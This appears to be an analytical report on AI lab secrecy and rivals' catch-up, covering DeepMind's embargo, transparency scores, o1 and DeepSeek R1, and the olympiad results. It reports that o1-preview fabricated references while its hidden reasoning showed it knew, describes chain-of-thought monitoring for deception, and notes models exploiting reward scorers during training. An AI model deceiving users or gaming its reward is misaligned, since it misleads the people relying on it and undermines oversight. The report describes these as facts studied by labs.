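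According to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026), DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field. A six-month hold is compatible with that commitment, since it delays a paper without preventing its publication.

Google published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI later built its GPT models on that architecture. DeepMind staff doubted that the company would release such a paper now, according to Mora's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

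### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest measure of what AI companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. It consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, and a company earns a point for each one if it discloses enough. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 questions about what went into a model (data, compute and training methods), 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about how people use it and how the company polices that use. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The team then sent the scores to the companies, which could correct them or disclose more, and this step raised the average score by almost ten points.

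| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The averages exaggerate how much company behaviour changed. In 2023 the researchers searched for information that was already public. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the average company made new information public on 16.6 indicators. For 2025 they rewrote the test, making 55 of the 100 indicators new and leaving only nine unchanged, and added companies, including two that scored 14. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 30% of the companies they contacted submitted a report, down from 74%, and companies that write their own reports tend to score much higher. The lower participation itself suggests that companies had become less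 willing to disclose, but the 17-point fall also reflects the harder test.

Individual items are easier to compare. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing how much training data and compute it used. About half of the companies described their training stages and the purpose of each, fewer than before, and Meta was among those that stopped. Meta had also said that it used 16,000 chips for its earlier model, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and a total of 7.38 million chip-hours. Wan and colleagues count this as a regression, although a competitor estimating what Llama 4 cost would probably find the chip-hours more useful. Knowing that OpenAI rented computers from Microsoft, its largest investor, would have helped a competitor even less. The training stages matter more because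 they are part of how a model is made.

A company's total score is a poor guide to how much its rivals can learn. Anthropic scored 46 in 2025 and DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of R1, scored 32. But DeepSeek earned four of the nine points for compute and three of the four for basic information about the model, while Anthropic earned none for compute and one for basic information. Anthropic scored higher overall because of areas such as usage policies and risk testing, where disclosure is useful to the public but doesn't help anyone train a model. On the 34 questions about what went into the model, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored three or less. IBM answered all 34, which shows that a company can disclose this much if it chooses. But IBM put the cost of building its model at about $10 million and had much less of a lead to protect.

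### Training compute and model size

Google told Wan and colleagues that it would not publish its training compute because the figure, together with the number of parameters, "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". The rule of thumb applied earlier to GPT-4 links training compute, parameters and training tokens, so anyone who knows two can work out the third. For example, dividing Meta's compute figure for Llama 3.1 405B by six times 405 billion gives about 15.6 trillion tokens. The same calculation for Gemini would reveal how Google balances model size against the amount of training text. Google has reason to think this information valuable, given how much compute DeepMind's 2022 finding about that balance saved. Google also said that such figures could help bad actors reverse-engineer its models.

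This objection is much weaker against publishing compute alone, which Ritchie (2026) asks companies to do in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*. She points out that they already know the figure because they need it for regulatory reporting. No company has directly reported the compute for any model on her timeline of leading models, and for almost all of the past year's models, outsiders do not have even a rough estimate. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* separates reported figures from Epoch AI's estimates, which Ritchie warns can be wrong by a factor of up to 30.

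According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Analytics Drift reports that developers released 80 of the 95 most notable models of 2025 without training code.

Ritchie wants the compute figures because they would help show whether AI is improving through more computing power or better methods. They would also help followers decide what to spend money on. If a leader's new model is better mainly because it is bigger, a follower should buy chips, and if it is better because of a new method, the follower should spend more on experiments. A well-funded rival trains similar models and can compare their speed and price with the leader's, so it can guess the answer better than the public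 can.

### Fewer company papers

Counts of papers suggest companies began publishing less before the Financial Times story. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which covers 1,527 papers on generative AI that companies published between 2020 and March 2025, reports some evidence of a broad fall from 2023 to 2024 that was particularly steep at Google DeepMind. The embargo may already have been in force before anyone reported it. Google had also merged its AI research groups in April 2023 and moved people to Gemini, and researchers building a product have less time to write papers.

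Two wider surveys found a slower decline. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of AI papers with industry funding has fallen by 14% since 2020, though other researchers engage with those papers more than before. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences had dropped noticeably by 2024 from its peak between 2018 and 2021. These shares could have fallen simply because universities published more, and both surveys include many companies far from the frontier.

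*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* also found that, since 2018, industry papers have documented their methods better than academic ones. One explanation it offers is that companies now publish mainly work that no longer gives them an edge, so they lose little by including the code and data. If that is right, followers still receive well-documented methods, but mostly ones that would not help them catch up with the leader.

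### Labs that changed course

Well before DeepMind's embargo, Anthropic was reluctant to publish. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, it wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities. By 2025 its stated reason was commercial. For 27 of the Index's 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that it was withholding proprietary information "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property".

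OpenAI moved slightly back towards openness with its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Google also publishes weights for a family of smaller models called Gemma. The latest, Gemma 4, comes from the same research and training infrastructure as Gemini 3, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*. A trailing lab can study an open-weight model in detail and may find traces of the methods used to build its larger counterpart.

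Meta and Mistral became less open. In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 without a technical report like the one for Llama 3.1. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) links this omission to Meta's fall in the Index. That July Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Mistral, a French company that had made its name with open weights, kept the weights of its Medium 3 model private, and its Index score fell from 55 to 18. However, a major American lab returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

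Chinese labs have done the most to make strong models and their methods public, and DeepSeek's R1 paper is the best-known example. But they also withhold some models and information. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, but in 2025 it offered its largest, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, only through an API. DeepSeek and Alibaba both scored zero on the Index's questions about usage data.

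Chinese labs show no sign of a general retreat from open weights in 2026. The best open models are Chinese, and in a 1 September ranking reproduced by Mozilla, open models took fifth to eighth place, behind four closed models. It is harder to tell whether Chinese papers have become less detailed, because a lab can keep publishing weights while explaining less about them, as Meta did with Llama 4. None of the 16 notable open releases Mozilla examined, from any country, came with a full account of its training data.

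### What a six-month embargo achieves

The effect of an embargo depends on how soon rivals would have had the idea anyway. Suppose DeepMind discovers a better way to train a model, and a rival that learns of it needs three months to train its own model, which is Epoch AI's estimate for a new run. The table shows how many months after DeepMind's discovery the rival has a model that uses the idea.

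| DeepMind's choice | Rival would find the idea alone after 4 months | Rival would find the idea alone after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 3 | 3 |
| Publish after 6 months | 7 | 9 |
| Never publish | 7 | 15 |

A six-month embargo delays a rival by six months or by the time the rival would have needed to find the idea itself, whichever is shorter. If the rival would have needed four months, the embargo delays it by four. DeepMind then gains nothing from the last two months of silence and risks the rival publishing first and taking the credit. If the rival would have needed twelve months, the embargo delays it by six, and the published paper saves it the other six.

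DeepMind can't know in advance which case it is in. If the two are equally likely, a six-month embargo delays the rival by five months on average, and permanent secrecy by eight. An embargo therefore gives up the most delay on the ideas that are hardest to rediscover, which would be a reason to block some papers altogether. When everyone is about to have the same idea, publishing after six months gives up almost no delay, and the researchers at least get their paper.

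The example assumes that the rival learns nothing until the paper appears. If DeepMind puts the idea into Gemini during the embargo, rivals can see that Gemini has improved and start looking for the cause. Mozilla estimates that open models match closed ones after about 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete. By that measure, an open developer would typically match a new Gemini before the embargoed paper came out. But it might use a different method, and then the paper would still be useful to it.

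Google's position in the race is little evidence of whether the embargo helped it. Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals in late 2025, but by August 2026 Google's models could not compete with the best American ones, according to Fortune (2026). Holding DeepMind's papers for six months could have contributed only slightly to either change.

### Costs to science and to recruitment

Critics object first that outsiders can check less. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that when researchers have only a model's outputs, they can prove that a capability is possible, but the model is much less useful for explaining why it behaves as it does. Researchers can't tell whether a result comes from the model or from hidden instructions, filters and tools around it. The company may also change or retire the model. The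 performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on one test of recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60% between March and June 2023. Nobody can repeat the test on those versions of GPT-3.5 because OpenAI has withdrawn them.

These problems come from private weights and would remain even if Google published every paper on the day it was finished. A six-month delay only postpones outside checks of a method. The reported suppression of unflattering results is more serious, because DeepMind's own staff can examine Gemini in ways that outsiders cannot.

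Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs Iris.ai, a Norwegian company that makes AI software for scientists, told The Next Web that the new rules would slow innovation. She found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project like AlphaFold so readily under them. The embargo reportedly concerned generative AI that mattered to Google's competition with other labs, so AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is a weak example. The Transformer is a better one, since many fields now use it and Google might have classed it as strategic.

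Secrecy may also make it harder to keep researchers. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff, found that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Its founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, which Zeki's researchers think may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. Current and former staff also mentioned rivals' cash offers, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and the shift from research to products. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, has used the labs' secrecy to argue for staying in academia and publishing openly, according to The Information.

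Where people went after leaving DeepMind suggests that most did not leave mainly for the freedom to publish. In the year to August 2026, a quarter went to Anthropic, which discloses almost nothing about how it trains its models and in 2025 hired 22 people for each one it lost. Another 21% went to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These moves also weaken the embargo, because a researcher who joins a competitor two months after a discovery knows what the unpublished paper contains. Even if a contract forbids sharing the results, the researcher still remembers which experiments worked.

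## OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1: reasoning hidden, then reproduced

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model. OpenAI hid the model's chain of thought, which API customers paid for without seeing and ChatGPT users saw only in summary. DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar scores, 130 days later, along with its weights and an account of its training.

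### Why OpenAI hid the reasoning

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, gives three reasons for hiding the model's chain of thought: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring it. It explains only the monitoring. OpenAI wanted to be able to check the chain of thought for signs that the model was, for example, manipulating a user. This requires the model to write its reasoning freely, so OpenAI could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies or please readers. But it did not want customers to see a chain of thought without such training. To partly make up for hiding it, OpenAI taught the model to repeat useful ideas from the chain of thought in its answer.

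OpenAI did use the traces for monitoring. In its system card for the full o1 that December, OpenAI (2024) reports that it used GPT-4o to look for deception in about 100,000 of o1-preview's responses and the traces behind them. GPT-4o flagged 0.17% of them. In 43 cases, o1-preview had made something up, often a reference, and its trace contained evidence that it knew. OpenAI could have run the same check if customers had also been able to read the traces, so the case for hiding them depends on the claim that a lab that shows its traces will feel pressure to clean them up.

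DeepSeek's experience supports that claim. Its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, produced traces that mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the company trained R1, the version for the public, to keep to one language, even though this slightly lowered its performance. It also applied its safety scoring to both the trace and the answer. OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid this kind of training.

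OpenAI did not elaborate on competitive advantage. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean stopping other developers from training on the traces. As a developer, he objected to running a complex prompt and having important details of how the model handled it hidden from him. OpenAI advised allowing about 25,000 reasoning tokens for some prompts, so customers could be paying for a lot of text they could not check. Researchers had to explain the model's behaviour from its answers alone, a problem Michaelov and colleagues also describe for private weights. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who later reviewed DeepSeek's paper for Nature, argued more broadly that unless developers share much of their process, it is very hard to tell whether their systems pose risks, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed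 in Landmark Paper*.

### What the announcement revealed

In the announcement, OpenAI said it had used large-scale RL to teach o1 to reason in a chain of thought, and that the process used data very efficiently. Two charts showed accuracy on AIME rising smoothly, both with the compute used for RL and with the compute used to think about each question. The charts may have been the most useful part for a rival deciding what to fund, because they implied that a modest first attempt should show some progress and that more compute would bring more progress.

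OpenAI also described what RL had taught the model to do, such as correcting its own mistakes, breaking hard steps into simpler ones and changing approach when stuck. It published sample traces from o1-preview on several difficult problems, including a crossword and a chemistry calculation. Other developers could see what a successful trace looked like, though they could not train a model on so few. The published scores also gave them a target. On AIME, GPT-4o scored 9.3%, o1-preview 44.6% and the unreleased full o1 74.4%. Rivals therefore knew from the first day that OpenAI had a much better model than any it was selling.

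The announcement left out the RL algorithm, the rule for scoring attempts, the size of the model and whether training had begun with human-written examples. DeepSeek had to develop its own method, and the supplement to the Nature version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes two approaches that the company tried and abandoned. One was a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of the reasoning. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and the model in training tended to exploit the scorer's errors. The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind had used in its Go program AlphaGo to explore possible moves. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and the search got stuck on mediocre answers.

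DeepSeek might have avoided some of this work if OpenAI had included a sentence on how it scored attempts. The announcement may even have misled rivals. It reported that o1 reached 93% on AIME when a learned scoring function was used to pick the best of 1,000 answers, and a reader could easily have concluded that training also required a learned scorer.

### How quickly others followed

DeepSeek put R1-Lite-Preview on its chat site on 20 November 2024, 69 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. DeepSeek (2024) claimed that the model performed at o1-preview's level on AIME and on MATH, another set of mathematics problems. Users could watch the reasoning as the model wrote it, and DeepSeek's notice included a chart, much like OpenAI's, of AIME scores rising with the length of the reasoning. *Reasoning Revealed*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, adds that the model was built on a smaller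 base model than DeepSeek's 236-billion-parameter model of the time.

A forum post from the same day, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, rated R1-Lite-Preview stronger than o1-preview at mathematics, similar at coding and weaker elsewhere. Its author had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind the frontier. A week later, Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview with open weights. *QwQ* (Willison, 2024) described the model as clearly inspired by o1.

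DeepSeek released R1 and R1-Zero on 20 January 2025. According to DeepSeek (2025), the licence let anyone use the weights commercially and train other models on R1's outputs. In the scores below, OpenAI reported those for its own models and DeepSeek reported the rest.

| Model | Released | Days after o1-preview | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 27 November 2024 | 76 | 50.0% |
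| o1, December version | 17 December 2024 | 96 | 79.2% |
| R1-Zero | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 77.9% |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 79.8% |

As with GPT-4, measuring OpenAI's lead from the announcement understates it, and rivals may have started work before then. Willison mentions rumours before the release about an OpenAI project codenamed "strawberry".

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and trained it with reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on examples of good reasoning. DeepSeek suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover.

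At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, following a short instruction to put its reasoning between two markers before giving its answer. Software scored the results by fixed rules. An answer to a mathematics problem earned 1 if it matched the known solution and 0 otherwise, and a program had to pass a set of tests. The model also earned a format reward, weighted equally, for putting its reasoning between the markers. The scoring did not assess whether the reasoning was sound. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network as a judge because models tend to find ways to fool such judges in long RL runs.

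The algorithm, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the answers to the same question with one another. If the $G$ answers to a question earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose that all 16 answers have the right format and four are correct. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has more influence on the model. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, none stands out and the model learns nothing from that question. The questions therefore have to be hard enough for the model to fail some of the time, but not every time.

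The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It does this by increasing the quantity

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability the updated model assigns to answer $i$, divided by the probability the model assigned when it generated that answer. The clip function holds this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, so raising a good answer's probability beyond the upper limit brings no further gain. $D_i$ measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. PPO, the usual method before GRPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the first, to predict how well an unfinished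 answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and compute.

DeepSeek ran this procedure for 10,400 steps, in which the model wrote more than five million answers. Its average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to the later version of *DeepSeek-R1*. The January preprint gives the final score as 71.0%. The difference may come from a jump that the later version describes after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer. OpenAI's o1 scored 74.4% in September, which is higher than the preprint's figure but lower than the later one.

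The traces grew longer during training, and the model began to recheck its work. The word "wait" was rare early on but became much more frequent after step 8,000. OpenAI had described similar behaviour in o1, and DeepSeek produced it by rewarding only the final answer and the format.

### R1 compared with o1

To make R1 easier to use, DeepSeek had R1-Zero write solutions to thousands of problems, kept the correct and readable ones, and had V3 tidy them up. It fine-tuned V3-Base on these examples and ran RL again. The resulting model produced about 600,000 more reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other tasks. It then trained V3-Base on the full set and finished with 1,700 steps of RL.

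R1 beat o1 on AIME by 0.6 percentage points, about a tenth of a question on a 15-question exam, so the two were level. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI because it had difficulty using o1's API from mainland China. On other tests, the Nature supplement shows a more mixed result:

| Test | o1, December version | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 2061 | 2029 |
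| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1 matched o1 where software can check the answers but trailed it on factual knowledge, which this kind of RL does little to improve. DeepSeek filtered its training data to remove text that matched the test questions, but acknowledged that paraphrases could have got through. R1 also scored 78.8% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad that took place after V3-Base's data ended, so it is unlikely to have simply memorised answers. On 24 January, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in a style-corrected ranking from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models.

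DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for V3-Base. This excludes the abandoned approaches. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, which 500 chips could supply in less than nine days. The final runs therefore account for little of the 130 days. DeepSeek needed the rest for experiments, and possibly to finish V3-Base, since it didn't release V3 until December.

### Did R1 learn from OpenAI's models?

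Press reports soon after R1's release said researchers at OpenAI believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek could not have bought o1's reasoning traces, because OpenAI did not sell them. Nolan (2025) suggested that o1's visible answers, which also went step by step, might have been enough to help train a rival, but noted that without access to DeepSeek's internal data, OpenAI would find it hard to prove DeepSeek had trained on them.

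DeepSeek responded when Nature published the R1 paper in September 2025. Its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. According to the supplement, V3-Base was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data deliberately added. However, some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. Its training data ended in July 2024, two months before o1's release, so those answers must have come from earlier models.

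If this account is accurate, o1's outputs cannot explain R1-Zero's ability at mathematics, because DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from V3-Base, with no fine-tuning stage in which it could have added o1's answers. R1 scored only 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, but on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, it scored 87.6 to R1-Zero's 24.7. If DeepSeek used OpenAI's outputs, they more likely helped with this later gain in helpfulness than with the reasoning.

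The denial leaves some room for that. It covers only reasoning examples, and R1 also learned from V3's fine-tuning data on other subjects. The preprint says DeepSeek tried several ways of making its first reasoning examples, including "directly prompting models" for detailed answers, but does not name the models. The supplement names only DeepSeek's own. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying it obtains proprietary datasets from outside suppliers, whose sources are also unknown.

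Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Nature's news team that the rebuttal was as convincing as one could expect in any publication. Tunstall could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but he thought other labs' replications showed that DeepSeek's recipe probably worked without them.

The US government made a stronger accusation in September 2026. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies ...* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, says DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to generate training data for models including R1. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3.

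These dates do not fit the original R1. At least eight of the 12 models came out after it, starting with Claude 3.7 in February 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, so they also fall outside the period the agencies gave. Later versions of DeepSeek's models may explain some entries. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, in time to use Claude 3.7 and the Gemini 2.5 previews, and released new versions of V3 throughout the year. The agencies may have grouped all of these versions under the names R1 and V3.

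GPT-4 and GPT-4o are the only entries on the list that clearly predate R1. The list includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", but OpenAI sold no models under exactly those names. The list omits o1, the model R1 is supposed to have copied. The advisory says in general terms that DeepSeek targeted reasoning, but the specific capabilities it lists are mostly ones such as legal work, creative writing and agentic functions, and do not include mathematics. Its section on DeepSeek gives no request counts or account records. The agencies may have evidence they cannot publish, but what they published doesn't show that o1's outputs helped produce R1.

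### Why the lag was so short

One explanation is that DeepSeek learned from the announcement that RL could produce reasoning, and roughly how. The preprint credits o1 as the first model to improve by lengthening its chain of thought, and says no earlier published method had matched its general reasoning. Knowing that o1 worked would also have helped DeepSeek persist when its early RL runs failed. Models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve on AIME, and DeepSeek succeeded only after moving to larger ones. DeepSeek does not date these failures, though, so they may have come before the announcement.

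DeepSeek may also have been close to the result already. It had worked on RL for mathematics in 2023, and in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, it published GRPO in a paper on mathematical reasoning. The supplement describes another RL experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model from August 2024. The training raised the model's AIME 2024 score to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. DeepSeek's wording doesn't make clear whether it ran the experiment before o1's launch or only chose a model that predated it. If it ran the experiment before the launch, it already had a working version of the method when OpenAI announced o1.

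The remaining possibility is that OpenAI's outputs saved DeepSeek time, but this has the weakest public evidence, at least for mathematics and code. Existing work and the encouragement of o1 together seem enough to explain the 130-day lag, though it is hard to say how much each contributed. Alibaba's release a week after R1-Lite-Preview doesn't help separate the two, because both labs could have finished at about the same time whether they had started early or reacted to o1.

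Dated records of DeepSeek's experiments and computing budget would best show how much R1 depended on OpenAI's work. If DeepSeek was already running large-scale RL on final answers in August 2024, the work was largely independent. If those runs began or suddenly grew in late September, o1's announcement probably prompted them. To test whether OpenAI's outputs played a role, OpenAI could publish the requests that DeepSeek-linked accounts made before January 2025, and investigators could look for the answers in DeepSeek's fine-tuning data. Researchers could also repeat the R1-Zero recipe on a large base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT. The Qwen2-Math experiment rules out exposure to o1, but that model could still have learned from earlier chatbots' answers on the web.

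Hiding the traces cannot have delayed DeepSeek by more than the total lag, which was 69 days for o1-preview's level in mathematics. It may have mattered more to developers without a large base model. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on AIME when DeepSeek trained it with its RL method, but 72.6% when it was instead fine-tuned on R1's examples. OpenAI withheld examples of this kind from such developers in September, but after 20 January they could generate as many as they liked with R1.

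## Results announced without method or access: Olympiad gold and Claude Mythos Preview

DeepSeek could have bought o1's answers while it was building R1. But when OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores at a mathematics olympiad in July 2025, and when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, almost no rivals could use the models, and the labs said little about how they had made them. Distillation from these models can explain little of what rivals did before access widened.

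### Gold-medal scores in July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students, who have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. Contestants must write proofs. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, software graded the model's final answers by comparing them with known ones, but proofs cannot be graded that way. A high score by a lab's model therefore suggested that the lab had found another way to reward good reasoning.

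OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July and Google DeepMind followed on Monday. Both models scored 35 out of 42, and Willison noted that both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. According to Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, IMO coordinators graded Google's proofs by the same criteria as the students', but did not check the model or how Google had run it. OpenAI asked three former medallists to grade its proofs. Thang Luong, who led Google's effort, objected that they had not used the official marking guidelines, according to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*

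Alexander Wei of OpenAI, whom Willison quotes, credited "general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute scaling", the latter of which means using more compute while the model works on a problem. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also said it had not trained the model specifically for the IMO. Google disclosed slightly more. Its model explored several solutions in parallel and combined them. Google trained it with new RL techniques on data that included theorem proving, and also gave it a collection of good solutions and some general hints on IMO problems. Neither lab explained how it had scored proofs during training, which is probably what a rival most wanted to know.

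OpenAI and Google cannot have learned from each other's announcements in two days, so they must have reached the result in parallel. The two-day gap reflects only when each chose to publish. *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* (Edwards, 2025) reports that the organisers had asked AI companies to wait until 28 July. The goal was also already public, since Google had reached the silver standard in 2024 with 28 points, using systems that took two to three days and needed experts to translate the problems into a formal language. The case is therefore weak evidence of how fast a lab can follow once it learns that something is possible. Any other lab that finished soon afterwards may also have done much of the work before July.

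Huang and Yang (2025) got the same result that month from a model already on sale. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, they had a model write a solution, look for errors in it and revise it. They first used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released before the contest, and later added Grok-4 and GPT-5. Each model solved five of the six problems this way, but scored between 21% and 38% when they instead picked the best of 32 ordinary attempts. Huang and Yang did not have to train a model of their own, so they were not followers in the usual sense. But their result shows that models on sale already had most of the ability, and that OpenAI and Google were withholding less than it seemed.

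That month, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, also described a system that solved five of the six problems, using proofs in a formal language that software can check.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

DeepSeek published the weights and training method of DeepSeekMath-V2 on 27 November 2025, 131 days after OpenAI's announcement, a lag one day longer than R1's. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a model to score proofs. DeepSeek collected 17,503 competition problems, had one of its own models write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for a fatally flawed one. It then used RL to train a verifier, a model that lists a proof's faults and predicts the mathematicians' score.

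A verifier trained in this way can predict the right score while reporting faults that don't exist. DeepSeek therefore trained another model to check whether the reported faults were real, and made its judgement part of the verifier's reward. The checking model's average quality score for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

DeepSeek then trained a generator to write proofs and assess them honestly. For an answer in the correct format, the reward was

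$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,m\,(1 - |s' - s|)$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the generator gave its own proof, and $m$ is the quality of the generator's self-assessment, from 0 to 1. A fatally flawed proof that the generator calls perfect earns nothing, but one whose flaws it correctly describes earns 0.24. For a proof with minor errors, the generator earns 0.62 if it admits them and at most 0.50 if it claims the proof is complete. It gets the full reward of 1 only for a complete proof that it correctly assesses as complete.

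For the hardest problems, the generator started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and rewrote the best, for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six IMO problems, the same number as the OpenAI and Google models. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human scored 90. The IMO result is somewhat weaker evidence than Google's, because the proofs were judged by experts working for DeepSeek, and because solutions to the problems had been online for four months.

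DeepSeek had worked on similar projects before the July announcements. It had published a model for writing formal proofs in April 2025, and the RL algorithm it used, GRPO, came from its own 2024 work. The announcements may still have encouraged it to try proofs in ordinary language. Shao and colleagues call Google's result "an existence proof" that language models can verify complex proofs. This is unusually direct evidence that a follower noticed a rival had shown something was feasible, but it does not show when DeepSeek began the project.

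Google also helped rivals measure their progress by publishing IMO-Bench, a set of tests that had guided its own gold-medal effort, in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). DeepSeek used part of IMO-Bench to compare its model with Google's, and reported that its own was ahead on the easier problems and competitive on the harder ones.

More people may have gained access to Google's model before November. Google had said it would give a version to mathematicians and other testers, and later to AI Ultra subscribers. DeepSeek could have collected some proofs that way, but its published method relies on its own models and human graders.

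### Mythos Preview's restricted release

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes it as a general-purpose language model that could also find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic expected other models to gain the same ability and wanted to give defenders a head start. It reports that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

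Anthropic published test results and a model card for Claude Mythos Preview, but not the training method. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the model card that much of the jump in performance came from a larger model. If he is right, rivals learned something about the approach as well as the result.

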